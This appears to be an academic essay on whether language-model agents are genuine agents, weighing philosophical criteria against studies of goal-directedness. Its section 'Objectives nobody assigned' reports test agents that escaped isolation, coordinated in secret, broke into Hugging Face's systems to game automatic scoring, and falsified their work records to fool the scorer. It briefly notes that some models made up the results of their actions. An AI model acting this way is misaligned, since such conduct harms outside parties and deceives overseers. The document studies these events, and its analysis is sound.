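A language-model agent is a large language model run in a loop with tools, memory and a task, so that its outputs change its surroundings. Unlike a robot vacuum cleaner, which does one job, it can repair a program, book a train or search a company's records, depending on what someone asks for in ordinary words. The model started out as a predictor of text, which few people would call an agent, so we can ask what each later step in building the agent adds.

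### From predicting text to carrying out a task

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains the first stage of training with the phrase "Elephants don't play". The model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability of coming next. An untrained model might rate "purple" highest. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the word that follows, "chess", and changes every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens.

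At this stage the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so on Butlin's account the model, like AlexNet, isn't an agent.

To produce text, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the input and runs again on the longer text. Its outputs now become inputs, but they affect only the text. In a later stage, people rate whole answers, or another program scores long chains of reasoning, and training makes the better ones more likely. A line such as "check the case where n is zero" may receive no reward itself but become more likely because it leads to better answers. This resembles the maze robot's left turn, so this stage seems to introduce the sensitivity to instrumental value that Butlin describes.

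Ordinary software around the model, often called a scaffold, supplies the rest. Suppose someone types, "The shop page crashes when the basket is empty. Please fix it." The model outputs a command to open a file. The scaffold carries out the command and adds the file's contents to the model's input. The model runs again and outputs a correction. The scaffold makes the change, tests the page and adds any error message to the input. This continues until the model outputs a message saying the job is done.

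The model's parameters don't change during this process, so it has access to the request, the commands and the results only because the scaffold keeps them in the text. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

| Step | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Predicting text | Knowledge of how texts continue, but no task |
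| Generating text | Outputs that return as input, within the text |
| Training on ratings and rewards | Steps that training has favoured for what they lead to |
| A request in words | A standing task |
| Tools in a loop | Input from the surroundings, including the effects of earlier outputs |
| Saved notes | A record that can outlast a single run |

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) points out that most of these systems still start only when a request, a schedule or some other event triggers them. They rarely have to judge whether anything needs doing. Ferreira still allows that a system could be an agent even if it acts only when told. This seems right, since a dog that runs only when someone throws a stick is still acting when it runs.

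### The case against

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set out in 2009, and conclude that language models are not autonomous agents.

A language model fails the condition of individuality. People make and maintain it, whereas a bacterium does this for itself. It is also hard to say whether the individual would be the text passing through the model, the fixed parameters, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

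A language model fails the normativity condition because its trainers chose the standard for its success and nothing is at stake for it. Barandiaran and Almendros cite as a sign of this that a model can often find a mistake in its answer when someone asks, but otherwise continues without correcting it.

They are less definite about interactional asymmetry, the condition that a system be the source of what it does. A bare model only responds to its prompt, like a ball rolling down a slope. But they grant that a model with tools and memory can partly shape what it responds to next through its outputs. They describe a chatbot as an "interlocutor automaton", which can take part in a conversation without having purposes of its own.

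The paper, published in a journal in 2025, covers ChatGPT Agent, a tool-using system from that year, but not the systems of 2026. The argument about individuality applies equally to the newer ones, because an agent that works on a shop page all day, however well, does nothing to keep itself in existence.

The remark about unnoticed mistakes is less convincing now that agents test their work and change course when a test fails. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that this only shows sensitivity to someone else's standard. Their case then depends on the claim that nothing is at stake for the model. That claim depends in turn on the argument from precariousness, whose last step is open to doubt.

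They also thought it too early to say whether such systems could even behave *as if* they were agents, because small errors accumulate when no person catches them. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that fifty steps are all right is only 36 per cent. This calculation assumes that no error is ever corrected, but an agent that gets an error message can try again.

There is now evidence that agents can persist at software work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI agents with skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a human expert would need for a task that METR predicts the model has an even chance of completing. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely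 measure Claude Mythos* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR tested in March 2026.

METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The figure also doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone, because agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who did them for comparison were new to the project.

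Even so, a long task in METR's sense is more than a collection of short ones. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts. Success at such tasks requires behaviour that stays organised around an end over many steps. That answers the doubt about whether language-model agents behave as if they were agents, at least for software, but it doesn't affect the argument about self-maintenance.

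### Is there one lasting thing that acts?

To say that something acts, we have to be able to pick it out and recognise it again. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is a problem for language-model agents. They name four conditions:

- identifiability: an observer can tell the agent from its surroundings
- continuity: it remains the same agent during a run
- persistence: it remains the same agent from one run to the next
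- consistency: its actions and the descriptions of it do not contradict one another

They think the underlying model threatens all four. It stores nothing between calls, its outputs are partly random, and a small difference in wording can change what it does. It also interacts with the world only through tokens. Shortening or rewriting the saved text can erase an earlier commitment.

These problems are not equally serious. *E. coli* also picks its new directions partly at random, and a person with severe amnesia acts when she makes tea, even if she won't remember it tomorrow. Identifiability and continuity are less of a problem if the candidate agent is the whole running system, including the scaffold and the record, rather than the model alone. Perrier and Bennett object that the continuity then depends on how somebody curates the record. That is true of many chats, but when a system runs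 for a long time, most of the record may consist of its own outputs and their results.

Sensitivity to wording is more damaging to the case for agency. If a stray phrase could make an agent drop its goal, the agent would hardly have that goal at all. Researchers can measure how easily this happens, and Perrier and Bennett want them to do so before, during and after deployment.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a threshold that a machine could in principle reach. On their model, three things always influence an agent's actions and goals: what it has learned and done as an individual, the ways in which it can interact with its environment, and the environment itself. Its actions and goals in turn change all three. A cat that develops a liking for pushing mugs off tables fits this description. A single-celled organism doesn't, in their view,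 because its reactions seem to depend on its kind and not on its own experience.

This reverses Barandiaran's verdicts by excluding bacteria and allowing that machines may qualify. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but thought that a suitable combination of existing parts might become an agent. They suggested joining an architecture for simulated characters with memories to modules like those of Coscientist, a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments.

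*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* describes an experiment with an agent that could save information and set its own tasks. The agent reused what it had stored in earlier runs and solved tasks it had proposed itself. But the tasks tended to repeat, the results depended on how the prompt was worded, and the agent could not form a representation of itself. It could use its history, but its goals don't seem to have developed much as a result.

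An earlier paper, van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, treats a language model as a dependent part of a larger agent that includes its user, because the user has to write the prompts and judge the results. This describes a chat quite well but is harder to apply to a run in which nobody intervenes for hours.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) propose a different requirement in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They sort systems into three classes. The simplest react without memory. Those in the second class have memory but transform their inputs by a fixed rule. In the third class, the rule changes as a result of what the system has done. Kagan and colleagues consider membership in the third class necessary but not sufficient for agency.

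The difficulty is to decide what belongs to the rule. Suppose a device works like this:

```
output = w × input
new w  = w + 0.1 × output
```

If w starts at 1, an input of 1 gives 1 the first time and 1.1 the second. The rule has changed if we count w as part of it, but if we count w as part of the device's memory, the rule consists of these two lines and never changes. A language model raises the same problem, because its parameters stay fixed during a run while the growing text changes how it responds to what comes next. Even a thermostat can be hard to classify. Kagan and colleagues list the on/off thermostat in the first class and the "bang-bang" thermostat, usually another name for the same device, in the second.

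### How steadily does a model pursue a given goal?

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities toward a given goal:

```
goal-directedness =
    (actual result − random result) /
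    (best result its abilities allow − random result)
```

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from a set of three, four or five. Each block is 5 to 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. Two blocks chosen at random are 15 centimetres high together on average. Suppose a model measures accurately enough when measuring is its only task that its towers should average 17 centimetres, but the towers it builds average 16. Its score is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

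Everitt and colleagues gave eight models four such tasks, with 30 runs of each. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

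The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the models performed well below their capabilities, so the wording affected their effort but didn't make them fully goal-directed.

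Newer models have replaced all eight, and the study left out the reasoning models of the time because they often made up the results of their actions. It also measured only goals stated in the prompt, whereas a model trained to keep its answers short might be using its abilities for that instead.

The score assumes that a system has a goal and measures how fully the system pursues it, so even with better models it would not show where agency begins. A thermostat that always did everything it could to warm the room would presumably get 1, while a lazy student would get a low score despite being an agent.

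*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, had to find its way through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It received each grid as text and moved one square at a time. It chose the best available move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent of the time on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a habit such as going right.

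The model could also take a detour for a purpose. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when there was a key and no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. The model may have learned from its training texts that keys usually matter in games. It behaved a little like Hershberger's chicks, which kept chasing the retreating bowl.

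Arghal and colleagues then trained a second, smaller network to predict each square's contents from the model's internal activity. It was right about 70 per cent of the time. Its best estimate of the goal's location was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. Of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent would have been right on the map the second network recovered.

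Evidence of this kind would show that the model has a target and can be mistaken about where the target is, like the squirrel digging in the wrong place. But some of these matches must be due to chance, since two of the four moves in an open grid are often equally good. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the recovered map.

The researchers also changed the model's internal activity to see whether it would move differently. Changing a single layer at the points in the text where they had read the map had no effect, but changing all the layers at once at certain other points did alter the moves. So the model's activity carries information about where the goal is, but the experiment did not show that this particular map guides the moves. The goal was in the text the whole time, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the model could keep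 pursuing something out of sight, as *Portia* does.

### Objectives nobody assigned

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026) examines how this happened. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack.

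OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents unsolvable problems. The agents looked for other ways to get a passing score, which led to the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the automatic scoring worked, more than to steal the answers.

Nobody had assigned the agents to attack a company, but the attack could have been a means to an objective that came from the test, getting a passing score. The CoinRun program also did something nobody wanted when it ran past the coin, but it may only have learned to move right. These agents, by contrast, found new means, divided up the work and gave up approaches that failed.

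Their behaviour also depended on what they believed. Many of them put so much effort into making the records of their work misleading because they believed, falsely, that the scorer would read those records and reject a pass obtained in the wrong way. On the argument from pursuing something that isn't there, this is good evidence of a representational perspective.

Some agents tried experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of a pass but would give the others useful information, so the goal of passing doesn't explain everything they did. In at least some cases they had little to lose, because they had nearly run out of time or thought that the scorer would reject them anyway. But Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help peers. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but still joined in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’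 behavior*, the LessWrong version of the same report, mentions one agent that refused to take part because it considered the plan malicious.

A devaluation test would help show what goal the agents were pursuing. If they were trying to learn about the scoring, their activity on Hugging Face should have fallen once the site proved useless for that. It did fall when the attack produced nothing relevant, but many runs had ended by then, which could also explain the fall.

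Much of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from their written reasoning. This can show what an agent considered, but it may leave out what led it to act, as people's explanations of their own behaviour sometimes do. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on a single week. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say that, apart from the removals they noted, it took out nothing important to their conclusions.

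It also isn't clear how training produced the behaviour. Redwood Research's shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation*, says that by OpenAI's account agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If this ever helped them earn reward, training could have strengthened the tendency. The investigation did not cover that period. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants AI companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how they arose.

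The incident is therefore strong evidence that language-model agents can pursue objectives nobody gave them, at least as a means to something else. It is weaker evidence that they have final goals of their own, and it doesn't show that success mattered to them the way food matters to a hungry animal.

### Does a language model perceive its targets?

The model in the grid experiment had a particular square as its target, but it received that square as a symbol in a text. Perrier and Bennett stress that such a system gets descriptions of things and doesn't sense them. Someone who reads in a letter that there is a mouse in the kitchen sees the ink but not the mouse. By Burge's standard, then, a model that works only with text doesn't perceive what the text is about.

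A language model comes closer to perceiving when it can take images as input. The software cuts a picture into small patches and feeds them to the model much as it feeds in words. Suppose the model correctly says that a mouse is the same size in two photographs, although its image is half as large in the second. The model might have something like size constancy, or it might have learned from texts how big mice are. Photographs of unfamiliar objects at various distances would be a better test. Even a clear success would not show that the model meets Burge's other requirement, that perceptions belong to a whole individual.

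To click on a button, an agent that uses a computer screen has to find the button's position in the image. But the button exists only in the image, so the agent has no distance to work out, and the button's size on the screen is its only size. The agent therefore hardly faces the ambiguity between size and distance that makes constancy necessary for a hunting cat.

Yet the agent can fail in both of the ways that distinguish a cat from a bacterium. It can choose the right button but click beside it, or it can click accurately on a button it has mistaken for another. Similarly, an agent that edits a file can bungle the edit or change an old copy it has mistaken for the current one.

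A language-model agent seems able to have targets without perceiving them in Burge's sense. Perception may well have been the first capacity in evolution to single things out, but engineers can build systems that single things out by name. This counts against treating perception as the only way to acquire a target, though it doesn't undermine the modest version of the target thesis as a claim about animals.

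### Whose perspective is it?

Representing a perspective is different from having one. Suppose someone asks a model to play a ship's captain who believes the hold is dry, although it has already sprung a leak in the story. To play the part well, the model has to keep track of both the leak and the captain's belief. A novelist does this too, and nobody thinks she shares her character's mistake.

A language model may have no equivalent of the thoughts a novelist has apart from her characters, because the helpful assistant that usually answers is also a pattern that training has made likely. But we can still ask which representations control what the system does outside the story. Suppose a captain in the story orders the crew to send for help. If the agent only writes the next line of dialogue, the captain's objective affects only the story. If it sends a real message to the coastguard, that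 objective controls its tools, whether we call it the captain's or the system's.

This suggests that a perspective, if there is one, belongs to a particular run and not to the model in general. The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on only a few models, yet they faced different problems and had different information, and one often had to request information from another. Parameters shared by many runs have no single task or view of the situation. A run has at most a representational perspective, since none of this evidence bears on whether anything is good or bad for it or whether it has experiences.

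### Verdicts

The table below applies the proposed starting points for agency to a typical system of 2026. Its model has learned from rewards as well as from texts. The system works in a loop on a task someone has given it, using tools and a saved record.

| Where agency begins | Is it an agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Life or self-maintenance (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | Its own activity does not produce or maintain it |
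| Response to affordances (Walsh, Fulda) | Probably | It uses what its surroundings offer and finds another way when one is blocked |
| Whole-organism behaviour (Burge) | Not as the account stands | The norms come from an organism's survival and reproduction, and it is not an organism |
| Movement to the best overall place (Pollon) | No | It has no needs to balance, and most of its tasks involve no change of place |
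| An image-like representation of a goal that causes movement (Mele, in Buehler's survey) | Unsettled | Arghal and colleagues could read the goal's location from a model's activity, but did not show that this representation caused its moves |
| Perception of what can be acted on (Nanay) | Doubtful | It can have targets, but it often knows them only through text |
| Flexible control (Tomasello) | Largely yes | It compares results with a goal, tries other means and can plan before it acts, though it did not evolve these abilities in his order |
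| Learning from the results of actions (Butlin) | Yes | Training with rewards selects steps for what they lead to; training on texts alone would not be enough |
| An individual history that shapes actions and goals (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil) | Partly | A saved record can shape what it does, but there is little sign of goals that develop with experience |
| A rule that changes with the system's activity (Kagan and colleagues) | Depends on the description | Its parameters stay fixed during a run while its record changes, and meeting the condition would not be sufficient |
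| Reasons (Davidson) | Unsettled | It has language and can state reasons, but the reasons it states may not be what causes its behaviour |
| Usefulness of the intentional stance (Dennett) | Yes | Treating it as having goals and beliefs predicts much of what it does, including some of its mistakes |
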